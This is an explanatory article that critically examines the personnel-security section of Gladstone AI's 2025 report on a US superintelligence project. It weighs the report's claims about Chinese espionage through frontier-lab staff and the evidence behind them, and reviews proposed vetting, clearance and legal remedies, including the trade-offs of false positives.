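# Gladstone AI's 2025 report on insider threats and personnel security at frontier AI labs

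## What is the report, and what is it based on?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consulting firm Gladstone AI, is a 62-page report on what the United States would need to build artificial superintelligence with government backing and keep China from obtaining it. The brothers use "superintelligence" to mean AI systems significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. Most of the report concerns buildings, supply chains, machines and chains of command. Pages 31 to 34 concern the people who work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The brothers argue there that foreign intelligence services, above all China's, can reach the labs' secrets through lab staff.

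Much of the evidence for that argument comes from unnamed people who spoke to the two authors, so it matters who the authors are and why these sources talked to them.

### The brothers and their firm

Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris are Gladstone AI's chief executive and chief technology officer, respectively. In 2016 they founded an AI company, since acquired by another firm, that went through the startup incubator Y Combinator, which Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, ran at the time. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris attributed their move into security policy to OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and to conversations with friends at the labs. The brothers began briefing US officials in 2021. They set up Gladstone AI with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, to do this as a business.

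The government is Gladstone's customer as well as its audience. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* described Gladstone as a four-person company that ran technical briefings for government employees and had a $250,000 State Department contract. In June 2025, after the report came out, the Air Force gave Gladstone an award worth up to $5 million, for which it had received one offer, according to Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*, an entry in a commercial contract database. The award is for work on AI in flight testing, which has no evident connection with lab security.

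These contracts brought access that few outside researchers have. For the State Department project the firm held workshops at which weapons specialists from across the government picked apart its draft recommendations, and the brothers' older friendships gave them a way into the labs. They write that they were hearing about proprietary training runs as early as 2020, when they had no official role at all. (They offer this as a sign of how badly the labs leak, and it is one of the few pieces of evidence in the report that they witnessed themselves.)

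Gladstone briefs officials on the dangers of AI, so it can sell more when they worry more. TIME noted that parts of the firm's 2024 report urged the government to invest heavily in educating officials about AI, and several recommendations in the 2025 report end with an offer to brief the reader in person. In March 2024 Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat, for *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organizations with a stake in its conclusions. That addresses the suspicion that a lab or an advocacy group was paying for the findings, but not the firm's own commercial stake. Consultants usually have such a stake, and it doesn't prove that anything they report is wrong. The title page of the 2025 report names no client.

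### The first investigation

The brothers had looked into lab security before. From 2022 to early 2024, they investigated the national security implications of frontier AI in work for the State Department. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) presents the results. It draws on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people: officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud companies and AI safety organizations, computing and security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the labs. Its main concerns are that someone could turn advanced AI into a weapon or that its makers could lose control of it. It treats poor security as a route to weaponization, since a thief could steal an American system and use it against the United States. The State Department paid for the report but did not adopt it, and a notice on the first page says that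 the views are the authors' own.

What lab employees told the investigators became public in pieces. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, many technical staff privately judged that their labs could not resist a sustained campaign of theft by a sophisticated attacker. In June 2024, the brothers told The Washington Times that researchers took their laptops to a Starbucks down the street to work. They also said that a security official at one lab had told a colleague not to worry about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model of comparable quality had appeared in public. The brothers found this baffling, and rightly, since a spy has no reason to reveal what he has stolen. The newspaper heard this story from Edouard Harris, who had heard it from an insider relaying a conversation between two other people.

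The best-known remark from this period appears in the 2025 report. A researcher told Harris and Harris of a running joke at their lab that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because spies were probably seeing all of its work. The joke is evidence that some staff suspected spying and expected little to be done about it, but not that a theft took place. In the same passage, Harris and Harris make a much stronger claim, which they attribute to lab insiders, that nation-states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They give no lab, model or date for any of these thefts.

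Some readers objected to the 2024 sample, including a social media commenter quoted by VentureBeat who thought a Twitter poll would have produced more representative data. The complaint is fair if the interviews are treated as a survey, but Jeremie Harris told GZERO that he and his colleagues looked for the main pockets of informed opinion, including skeptics of AI risk, and approached people they already knew were important. Investigators commonly choose informants this way. The method is good at finding that a problem exists somewhere but poor at measuring how common it is, which matters when the 2025 report makes claims about "all" or "most" labs.

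### How the brothers made the 2025 report

Two events led to the second investigation. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he predicted that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and that the U.S. government would then consider steps as drastic as nationalizing the research. OpenAI had fired him earlier that year, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence. Edouard Harris said in *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he and his brother started work in the wake of Aschenbrenner's essay. They were not sure that such a project was the right decision, but they were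 convinced that somebody ought to think it through before a crisis forced a decision.

Over twelve months, the brothers interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at top labs, people who had run cyber operations for governments, constitutional lawyers and data center builders. They also toured a working data center with former members of elite military units and visited dozens of congressional offices.

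The brothers use this material to ask which problems the government and the labs would have to solve for a joint project to succeed. They neither recommend nor oppose launching one. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, read them the same way for TIME, though he found the tone hawkish. Whether or not a project goes ahead, the brothers want the existing labs secured at once, and they hold that the United States has no real lead over China until that happens. They also rule out, under current conditions, any agreement that depends on trusting Beijing. Someone who rejects those premises can still accept much of what they say about spying, but will probably weigh the drawbacks of the remedies differently.

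The personnel section is the first of three on the security of AI developers. The other two cover cybersecurity and eavesdropping on sensitive conversations. A much longer part on data centers comes before these three, and in it the brothers conclude that cheap sabotage could disable a $2 billion facility for six months or more and that many essential components come from China. The material after the three sections covers the control of AI systems and who should command them.

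The public version of the report has passages blacked out. The brothers say an unredacted version circulated inside the Trump White House in the weeks before publication. Perrigo asked the White House for comment and got no reply.

### Insiders, weights and algorithmic secrets

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorized access harms the organization. The insider may do so deliberately, under pressure, or unknowingly. For example, an engineer might sell files to a competitor or talk too freely at a party.

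Personnel security is the defense against insider threats. It means deciding who gets access to sensitive work and watching for trouble afterwards. It includes vetting, a check on a person's background, ties and conduct that any employer can carry out within the law. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. A private lab's unpublished research is normally a trade secret and not classified, so a researcher can work on the most advanced models without ever applying for a clearance. The brothers want a national project to screen its people far more closely than the labs do now, and more quickly than the government's clearance process allows.

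An insider could take two kinds of things, and the difference between them explains why the brothers care so much about staff. The first is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. The victim then loses its lead in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and falls behind if the thief has discoveries of its own to add. But weights are large files on a company's servers, so a lab can restrict who opens them and watch what leaves the network. These controls can fail. A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about a flaw that, in his assessment, would have let any employee take weights off the servers undetected. Engineers can, however, find and repair such a flaw.

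Algorithmic secrets are unpublished ideas and methods that make training cheaper or better, and researchers carry them in their heads. Current and former lab researchers told the brothers that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. As an example, the brothers suppose that a model costs $10 billion to train with openly known methods, including hardware, and that a rival with the stolen idea could train it for $1 billion. They say these dollar figures are hypothetical. The ten-minute figure also seems to be rough, since it becomes five minutes a few pages later.

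Their real example is DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The brothers credit three conceptually simple techniques, all published by DeepSeek, with raising the model's computing efficiency more than tenfold. This supports the claim that a short idea can be very valuable. But it also shows that a Chinese lab can find such ideas itself, so rapid progress in China is not in itself a sign of theft.

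If the researchers are right about the ten minutes, a lab can't protect its best ideas with firewalls, only by choosing whom to hire and whom to tell.

### What a reader can check

The brothers link some of their claims to public documents. Those linked in the personnel section include a Justice Department document in the case of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, a think tank's survey of Chinese espionage in the United States since 2000, and an opinion article about unofficial Chinese police stations. These sources establish that Chinese espionage in the United States is extensive and has touched at least one large AI company. The brothers rely on interviews for their claims about how far China has got inside any particular lab today.

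Gladstone withheld the names of sources, many of whom would presumably not have talked otherwise. Jeremie Harris said on The Cognitive Revolution that people at OpenAI were very nervous and begged him not to tell anyone they had spoken, whereas people at Anthropic seemed comfortable openly disagreeing with their leaders. One former researcher told Harris and his brother that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

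Readers cannot tell how many people the report's anonymous quotes come from. Early in the report, a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, says that if legislators knew how compromised a certain lab might be, many would want to "shut this all down". In the personnel section, a former defense official with counterintelligence experience, who believes that China has almost certainly penetrated all the labs, says that legislators who understood the problem would immediately push for tighter controls. These may be two people who reached the same view separately, or one person described in two ways. Readers also cannot judge how well placed a source was, or whether people worried about security were the most likely to agree to talk. The report does include some dissent. One former OpenAI researcher disputed its claim that lab executives underestimate foreign espionage;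 he guessed that OpenAI's leaders understood it well enough and did not care.

The redactions also make the report harder to assess. The brothers randomized the length of the blacked-out text, so readers can't tell from its size how much is missing. They say that people they interviewed asked them to withhold details of possible attacks on data centers, but readers can still follow the reasoning without those details. One redaction in the personnel section is a bigger problem. The brothers write that executive authorities and other tools could help a project deal with researchers who fail its security checks, then black out what appears to be the description of those tools. Without that description, outsiders can't judge whether the tools are lawful or would work.

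Edouard Harris said one reason for publishing the report was that specialists could then point out specific errors. That is a reasonable hope for the chapters on chips and power supplies, since many engineers are free to dispute them publicly. But the people who could correct the claims about spies inside the labs are mostly lab employees and intelligence officers, few of whom can speak in public.

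## How, according to the report, could foreign intelligence reach the labs through their staff?

Harris and Harris build their case over several pages without numbering its steps. Set out in order, it comes to this:

1. A lab's most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation.
2. China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), its main civilian intelligence service, gets people to hand over secrets by putting pressure on their relatives, money and property in China.
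3. Many researchers at US frontier labs have relatives, money or property there.
4. The labs put speed first, hire through social networks and leak freely, so they are unlikely to stop someone who gives in.
5. China has therefore almost certainly penetrated all of them.

Claims 1 to 4 describe an opportunity. To conclude that China has already taken it, the brothers also rely on the judgment of people who have worked in intelligence.

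### Secrets short enough to tell

In the brothers' hypothetical example, one stolen insight cuts the cost of training a model from $10 billion to $1 billion. A thief who still spent $10 billion would get a model that would cost $100 billion to train without the insight. Aschenbrenner similarly estimated in *Situational Awareness* that stolen algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

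It is doubtful that a single insight can do this. The brothers' real example, DeepSeek's tenfold gain, came from three techniques together. If each contributed equally, each made training a little over twice as efficient, and a thief who learned only one would still pay about $4.6 billion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested a range of innovations in language model training and found that most gave small gains, which came to less than tenfold overall. It concluded that the bigger gains may depend on scale, so that builders with more computing power benefit most. The lab researchers could still be right that a few tenfold insights exist, but a thief short of chips, as China is, would get less out of them. The brothers cite the head of DeepSeek as saying that US export controls are the main limit on Chinese progress.

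A thief who learns which idea worked can also skip the ones that failed. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), researchers have to run experiments to develop and validate a new method, and some of these involve training large models. Ten minutes is probably long enough to say which idea worked, but perhaps not to explain how to implement it. Aschenbrenner thought that many people at a lab might need the basic idea behind a breakthrough but that only dozens needed the key details of how to implement it. He also pointed to trading firms that keep their secrets even though their staff could give away the firm's whole edge in an hour's conversation.

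### Pressure through relatives in China

Harris and Harris say that China pressures its own citizens and ethnic Chinese abroad, including some US citizens, particularly those with family or financial ties to the mainland. According to intelligence professionals who have worked to counter this pressure, it builds in stages. It typically starts with small punishments, such as limits on a relative's healthcare or career. If these fail, the authorities may confiscate the person's assets, then imprison relatives or make them disappear. They may also physically intimidate the person in the United States, using infrastructure they have set up there for that purpose.

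As evidence, the report cites a story from a former senior national security executive. A power cut in Oakland left a dormitory at Berkeley without electricity and most of the campus without internet. The student assistant in charge of the dorm told a US counterintelligence unit that the Chinese students were panicking, because they had to check in at set times and now couldn't. If they missed a check-in, a mother's insulin might not arrive, or a brother might not get permission to travel.

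The story passed through at least two people before it reached the brothers, and they give no date for it. The executive took it as a sign of how tightly China controls its "operatives", but nothing in it shows that any of the students collected information for anyone. If the story is accurate, it is alarming because it shows that China closely watches students abroad and can readily punish their families, though it doesn't show espionage at an AI lab.

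Public evidence that China threatens the families of people abroad is strong. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its media partners interviewed 105 people abroad whom Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said police or state security officers had intimidated and interrogated their relatives in China. The journalists also obtained an internal police textbook and security guidelines on identifying and controlling targets. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cites research finding illegal Chinese police stations in more than 50 countries, including the United States. A Chinese embassy spokesperson, quoted in ICIJ's *What is the China Targets investigation?*, called "transnational repression" a groundless accusation.

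But ICIJ describes the people in the investigation as dissidents, Uyghurs, Tibetans and others who had criticized the government, and the authorities wanted to silence them. The same threats could presumably force an engineer to reveal information, but that is an inference with much less public evidence to support it. ClearanceJobs, a website for people who hold security clearances, calls the evidence that China uses relatives to force people into espionage "thin".

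Motives other than coercion are easier to find in the cases that reach court. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, writes that insiders have stolen for China out of "patriotism or profit". One engineer, who worked for Rockwell and later Boeing, wrote to a Chinese institute around 1979 offering his services. A principal engineer at Coca-Cola took formulas for food-can coatings as part of a plan to gain a stake in a new company and Chinese government awards. Court records may well undercount coercion, because people acting under threat have good reason to hide it. But pride and money also motivate people with no family in China, and the brothers say much less about these motives.

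### Who works at the labs

The brothers' figures for lab staff come from one senior researcher at a leading US lab, who told them that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born and that "a pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. They write in the executive summary, without citing another source, that Chinese nationals are "a large fraction" of frontier researchers.

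Judging by public data, the estimate of foreign-born staff looks sound. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of 675 authors who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. Of those working at US institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. By 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at US organizations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to Paulson Institute figures in a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished.

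These samples include university researchers as well as company staff. For a single company, Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that all eleven researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China. According to a leaked list of the same team, described in Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*, half its members were from China. NDTV reported that the list had 44 names and supposedly came from an anonymous employee, and that Meta had not confirmed it.

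None of these sources gives the number of Chinese nationals. A researcher who earned a first degree in Beijing twenty years ago may have been a US citizen for much of the time since. But the coercion argument depends more on relatives than on citizenship, and most people who grew up in China presumably have relatives there. It seems safe to say that many frontier researchers have family whom the Chinese government could reach, though these data don't show how many.

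### Ethnicity, nationality and leverage

Harris and Harris also make the broader claim that the MSS targets ethnic Chinese "as a matter of highest-level national policy". They acknowledge in a footnote that public sources tend to stress nationality over ethnicity, but they say several former defense and intelligence officers were very clear that ethnicity came first. They add that this fits some of Xi Jinping's recent statements, and link to an Al Jazeera article about his call for ethnic Chinese to tell Beijing's story. A call for favorable publicity is weak evidence of how an intelligence service picks its targets.

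Some of Tromblay's cases support the claim. In 1991 senior Chinese officials gave a banquet for Walter Liew, a businessman in the United States. They described him as "a patriotic overseas Chinese", and one of them gave him directives about what he could contribute next. But Liew later got trade secrets from Robert Maegerle, a retired DuPont engineer who was useful because he knew the company's plants. *China's Relentless Pursuit of Western Technologies*, by the security consultancy TorchStone Global, calls it a false stereotype that China recruits only ethnic Chinese, or only by using their families, though it grants that China does both. The officers the brothers spoke to may be right about priorities, but someone looking for Chinese agents only among ethnic Chinese would miss some of them.

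Ethnicity is a poor guide to whom the MSS can pressure. An engineer with no Chinese ancestry may have parents-in-law in Shanghai whom it could threaten, while a Chinese American whose family emigrated four generations ago may have no one left in China.

An approach from the MSS does not make someone a spy. Tromblay describes how Yanjun Xu, an MSS officer, targeted an engineer at GE Aviation. Xu was behind a LinkedIn correspondence in which a Chinese university official invited the engineer to give a technical talk. He later asked the engineer to copy a directory of company files onto a hard drive and arranged to meet him in Europe. The authorities arrested Xu when he arrived in Belgium to collect the files, and he became the first MSS officer to stand trial in an American court. It would have been a mistake to treat the engineer as compromised because the MSS had targeted him. US investigators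 have made similar mistakes. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation.

Harris and Harris call Chinese researchers "invaluable to American tech for generations" and expect their work to go on helping the United States compete with China. Sheehan gives that contribution more weight, telling Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of US AI research and that he found it very hard to imagine thefts large enough to match that. He was comparing totals over many years. The brothers mainly fear a single theft just before someone builds superintelligence, which an excellent record until then would not make up for. How much the two views conflict depends largely on whether one expects such a moment.

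### How the labs hire and talk

The brothers trace the labs' habits to the way Silicon Valley has always worked. A startup that moves fast may succeed enormously, and at worst it folds. Researchers hire and recommend people they know, often through social networks that are publicly visible online, and give little thought to national security. A foreign service could use the same networks to work out whom to befriend.

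There is better evidence of weak security at the labs than of the coercion of their staff, because the brothers and several of their sources saw the weak security firsthand. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with basically no background checks and few internal barriers. Edouard Harris said on The Cognitive Revolution that security had been "truly catastrophically bad" at the time of the brothers' first investigation and that the labs had since made some progress, though nowhere near enough.

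Harris and Harris mostly blame the problem on executives and researchers who underestimate China. A former OpenAI researcher guessed instead that the company's leaders knew the risk and did not care. He thought nobody would fire them for bad security, while spending on security might make them lose the race and, with it, their power and their "chance at glory". He expected them to count on a light punishment from the government. If he is right, the briefings on foreign threats that the brothers want the government to give the labs would not change much, because they would not alter the leaders' incentives.

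Weak security also doesn't show how the secrets get out. Metz and Tan call fears of Chinese nationals stealing from US companies "not unfounded", and give the example of a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. They do not say that the hacker was Chinese or had help from an employee. Harris and Harris cite public reports of Chinese spying on American AI and cloud companies, but these also mostly describe hacking, and the former Google engineer is the only clear insider in their examples.

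### Has China penetrated the labs?

The brothers write on the first page of their executive summary that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated," referring to the Chinese Communist Party. They add in a footnote that other powers have probably penetrated the labs too. Jeremie Harris was more certain on The Cognitive Revolution, where he said there was "no way in hell" that the labs were not penetrated.

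In the personnel section, this claim rests on the former defense official's assessment that the penetration was severe. He may have had excellent grounds for it, but the brothers do not report them. The closest they come to describing an unpublicized theft is a former senior intelligence official's account that China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. They do not say whether an employee or a hacker took it.

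Others have inferred the same thing from how easy theft would be. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who thought bribing the cleaners would be enough and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research. Andreessen called this "my own assumption".

An example with invented numbers shows why people who know espionage find the conclusion so natural, and why it is still uncertain. Suppose 300 researchers at a lab have close ties to China, and each independently has a 1% chance of passing on secrets. The chance that at least one does so is about 95%, even though about 297 of the 300 would be innocent. If each researcher's chance is 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 26%. Nobody has the real numbers. As Sheehan told Nikkei Asia, "We cannot know what percentage of people are doing economic espionage." A former counterintelligence officer may be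 able to estimate the rate better than an outsider, but an outsider can't check that estimate.

Harris and Harris write that "we should assume" the Chinese government has all the algorithmic secrets of all US labs and has passed them to its leading AI companies, though one spy in a lab would not give China everything the lab knows. In a footnote, they say they have no specific information about which companies these are, and they list likely ones.

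It is sensible to plan a secure project as if the enemy already knows today's secrets, because wrongly assuming the secrets are safe could do much more harm than wrongly assuming they are stolen. The assumption can therefore be a good rule for planning even if it is false. But the brothers sometimes use it for more than planning. In their introduction they write that, until someone secures the labs, "there is no lead for us to lose". That is a claim about where the United States stands, and a cautious assumption cannot establish it.

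### Chinese progress without theft

Chinese labs have done well, as one would expect if China were getting every American secret, but Harris and Harris accept that there is another reason. They call the labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage" and say in a footnote that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models make it clear that China is making significant progress of its own on algorithms. They also name DeepSeek among the companies that have probably received stolen secrets. Both could be true, since a lab can invent some methods and receive others.

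In the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Johnston and Zegart traced the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found career records for 271. Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had worked only at Chinese institutions. China's pool of researchers has also grown quickly. Half of those presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to Economist figures cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

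Other researchers trained in the United States and then returned to China. Johnston and Zegart found 80 DeepSeek authors who had at some point held a US affiliation, most of whom are now in China. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, only 10 had moved to Chinese institutions by 2025, but one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes some of the world's best open models. People who change jobs are usually entitled to take their skills and general knowledge with them. Some may also take trade secrets, which outsiders find hard to distinguish from those skills and knowledge.

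The gap between American and Chinese models does not show whether China is stealing the labs' ideas either. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A country might be about that far behind if it stole every idea but lacked the chips to use them promptly, or if it stole nothing and had good researchers of its own.

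## What vetting and clearances does the report propose, and what stands in the way?

Harris and Harris spend about two pages on remedies, mostly for a government-backed project that does not exist yet. They want the existing labs secured at once, but they don't say which of these measures a private company could adopt on its own today. That matters because the government can demand things of people on a secret project that an ordinary employer can't.

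### Family, travel and phones

The brothers want the project to ask recruits in detail where they have traveled and where their relatives live, and to check the answers against other records, because they say Chinese intelligence puts pressure on people through their families. These checks can show which recruits are exposed to such pressure, but not whether any of them have given in to it.

The brothers write that a project will have to make "hard choices" about whom to include, but they don't say whether having close relatives in China would be enough to keep someone out. They believe a large fraction of frontier researchers are Chinese nationals, so a strict rule would exclude much of the project's talent, while a lenient one would leave most of the exposure in place.

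Monitoring would continue after hiring and cover people's communications and "employee atmospherics", roughly the mood of the workforce. Staff would also hand over their personal phones and laptops for review. The brothers acknowledge that such measures are "privacy-violating", but consider them basic for any government-backed project that might produce weapons of mass destruction. Monitoring can detect problems that arise after a background check, such as a threat to a relative, which may come years later. It would do less to stop a ten-minute conversation, because an engineer could leave the phone at home.

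The brothers write that these measures slow research and frustrate researchers. They add that some of the most capable people may be compromised, so a project would have to give up some technical talent for security. They also want to move the work far from cities to make eavesdropping harder, and they accept that some researchers would refuse to live in a remote place under close surveillance. They suspect that many of the best would come anyway because they see the work as a calling, but this is a guess, and other companies would pay these researchers very well to stay in San Francisco.

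These drawbacks are serious by the brothers' own standard, because they think falling behind China through excessive security would be as bad as falling behind through theft. They propose that industry build tools to make secure computing less of a nuisance, perhaps with a government subsidy. Such tools might save researchers time, but they wouldn't make up for the loss of colleagues who failed the vetting.

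### How an ordinary clearance works

Under the federal rules for government contractors in the eCFR, a lab may request clearances only for research staff who need classified information to carry out a classified contract. It must keep requests to a minimum and may not build up a reserve of cleared employees. The employee fills in a detailed questionnaire, investigators check it, and officials decide whether access is clearly consistent with national security. A cleared employee may see only the classified information that the job requires.

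Most people at a frontier lab do unclassified work and so fall outside this system. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report for the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest extending clearances to AI researchers whose work matters to the nation but is not part of a federal contract. They note that this would help only with US citizens.

The brothers' sources complained that the process is too slow, and the figures support them. According to ClearanceJobs, a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. A government progress report, *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, gives a lower average of 57 days by early 2026, but that covers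 only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

Their other complaint was that investigators ignore useful information. The brothers list the dark web, analysis of phone numbers, searches of foreign sources in a person's native language, and phone advertising identifiers, which can help show where someone has been. Investigators don't always use the government's own records, either. One expert on background checks told the brothers that a criminal record in one county may be unknown if the person moves across the country.

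Searching Chinese sources in Chinese could well find things that an American questionnaire misses, but it is less clear that more data would speed up the process. More than half of the 243 days are spent on the decision, and officials with more material to weigh might take longer unless the government also hired more of them or simplified the rules.

### Limited Access Authorizations

Non-citizens can't get a clearance, so Harris and Harris propose "aggressively expanding" the Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which gives a non-citizen restricted access to specified classified information. They say the LAA helps the US government's national laboratories hire foreign talent.

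Existing rules keep Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) narrow, so there is little to expand. The eCFR reserves them for rare cases in which a non-citizen has unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. An LAA never covers Top Secret information, intelligence information or the nuclear secrets known as Restricted Data. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, a guidance page from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, adds that access ends with the program for which the agency approved it. Applicants still undergo the level of investigation used for Top Secret. Before applying, the employer must also get either an official ruling that the information may be disclosed or an export license.

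An LAA can't cover information that US officials haven't cleared for release to the holder's own country, which makes it nearly useless for the people the brothers worry about most. A Chinese researcher could see only secrets that the United States was willing to show China, which would presumably not include how to build superintelligence. An expanded program might bring in British or Canadian researchers, but to admit Chinese nationals, the government would have to drop this restriction as well as grant more LAAs.

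### Private checks and legal cover

The brothers would avoid the government's queue by having private firms do the background checks. They think a company that picks the right providers can vet people better and much faster than the government, though they give no figures for the checks' speed or accuracy. The president would then certify the results by executive order, so that a person who passed could join the project. The same order would authorize labs to hire and fire people based on the checks, to protect the labs from wrongful termination lawsuits.

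State law is one obstacle to vetting. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where an employer who buys an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, July 2026) cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons said these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

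Discrimination law is another. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so a lab's main risk is a claim that it had an unlawful one. Three federal laws matter most:

- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to hire or fire by race or national origin.
- Section 1981, an older civil rights law, forbids racial discrimination in contracts, including employment contracts, and the Supreme Court has read it to cover ancestry.
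- The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents. It gives people on temporary work visas no such protection.

An executive order could help the labs, because Title VII lets an employer reject or dismiss someone who fails a security requirement if the requirement belongs to a program established by statute or executive order. Immigration law has a similar exception for citizenship rules that a law, an executive order or a government contract imposes. But the Title VII exception doesn't extend to Section 1981 or to California's laws. Khawam and Schnabel think Congress could override the California disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

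Harris and Harris also warn of "constitutional roadblocks" without naming any. Two likely ones are equal protection, if officials singled people out by ancestry, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, if officials went through employees' phones. The Constitution mostly restrains the government rather than private employers, so these problems would grow as the government took over more of the vetting.

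Mitch and colleagues describe a middle option in which the government would investigate lab employees without granting a clearance and let the lab decide what to do with the findings. These investigations could cover foreign nationals, but the government would need new legal authority to conduct them. A simpler version would have labs submit names for a pass-or-fail check against security databases. Chemical plants once had to submit their workers' names for a check against a terrorism watchlist, and the program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

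### Why a flag is not proof

No vetting system is perfectly accurate, and spies are presumably rare among lab staff, so most of the people a check flags could be innocent. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, 5 of whom are compromised, and uses a check that catches 80% of compromised people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 4 compromised employees and about 100 innocent ones, so only about 1 in 26 of the people flagged would be compromised. If the lab dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 100 innocent people and keep one compromised employee.

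A second check can help or hurt, depending on how the lab uses it. The figures below assume it is as accurate as the first and that the two checks' errors are independent.

| Whom the lab flags | Compromised staff flagged (of 5) | Innocent staff flagged (of 1,995) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails a single check | 4 | About 100 |
| Only those who fail both checks | About 3 | About 5 |
| Anyone who fails either check | Nearly 5 | About 195 |

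If the lab acts only when both checks flag someone, it spares nearly all the innocent staff but misses about two of the five spies. Continuous monitoring looks more like the last row, with the checks repeated indefinitely. With a new check every month, close to half of the innocent staff would fail at least one within a year.

Real checks are unlikely to be independent. If the first check flags people because they have family in China, a second one that asks about family will flag the same people and add almost no information. An investigator who looks at something different, such as unexplained money or unusual downloads, adds much more. A flag is therefore best used to start an inquiry. The brothers don't say how much evidence a lab should need before it dismisses someone.

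Restricting access also reduces the number of false alarms. If only 100 of the 2,000 employees can reach the most valuable secrets, the check will wrongly flag about 5 of them, few enough to investigate properly. But a foreign intelligence service would target those 100, so spies might be more common among them than among other employees.

Mitch and colleagues point out that incomplete or outdated government records can cause false alarms. They also warn that checks designed to find spies and terrorists may miss employees who are careless or who want money.

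### Vetting by role

Khawam and Schnabel would fit the vetting to the job. They start from the deemed-export rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defense and chip companies have followed this rule for decades, using written plans that specify who may see what. Khawam and Schnabel want every frontier lab whose foreign staff might see controlled information to have such a plan. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. People who work with unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or turn off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation. Labs would also record staff prompts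 to internal models and the outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any stored file.

Under this approach, nationality alone would not disqualify anyone. Khawam and Schnabel take their test from an arms export rule based on regular travel to certain countries, business or financial ties there, and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. The test would flag an American citizen with a secret business in Shenzhen, whom a ban on Chinese nationals would miss. Read literally, though, it would also flag a researcher who phones her mother in Nanjing every Sunday. Unless vetters used judgment about which contacts matter, the test could exclude many of the same people as a ban.

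Khawam and Schnabel concede that some employees would still be excluded from some work. A Chinese national needs an individual license to work with controlled technology and has to stay away from that work while the application is pending. The government's policy is to refuse licenses for military technical data. Khawam and Schnabel would keep these employees out of certain weapons tests but not away from models in general.

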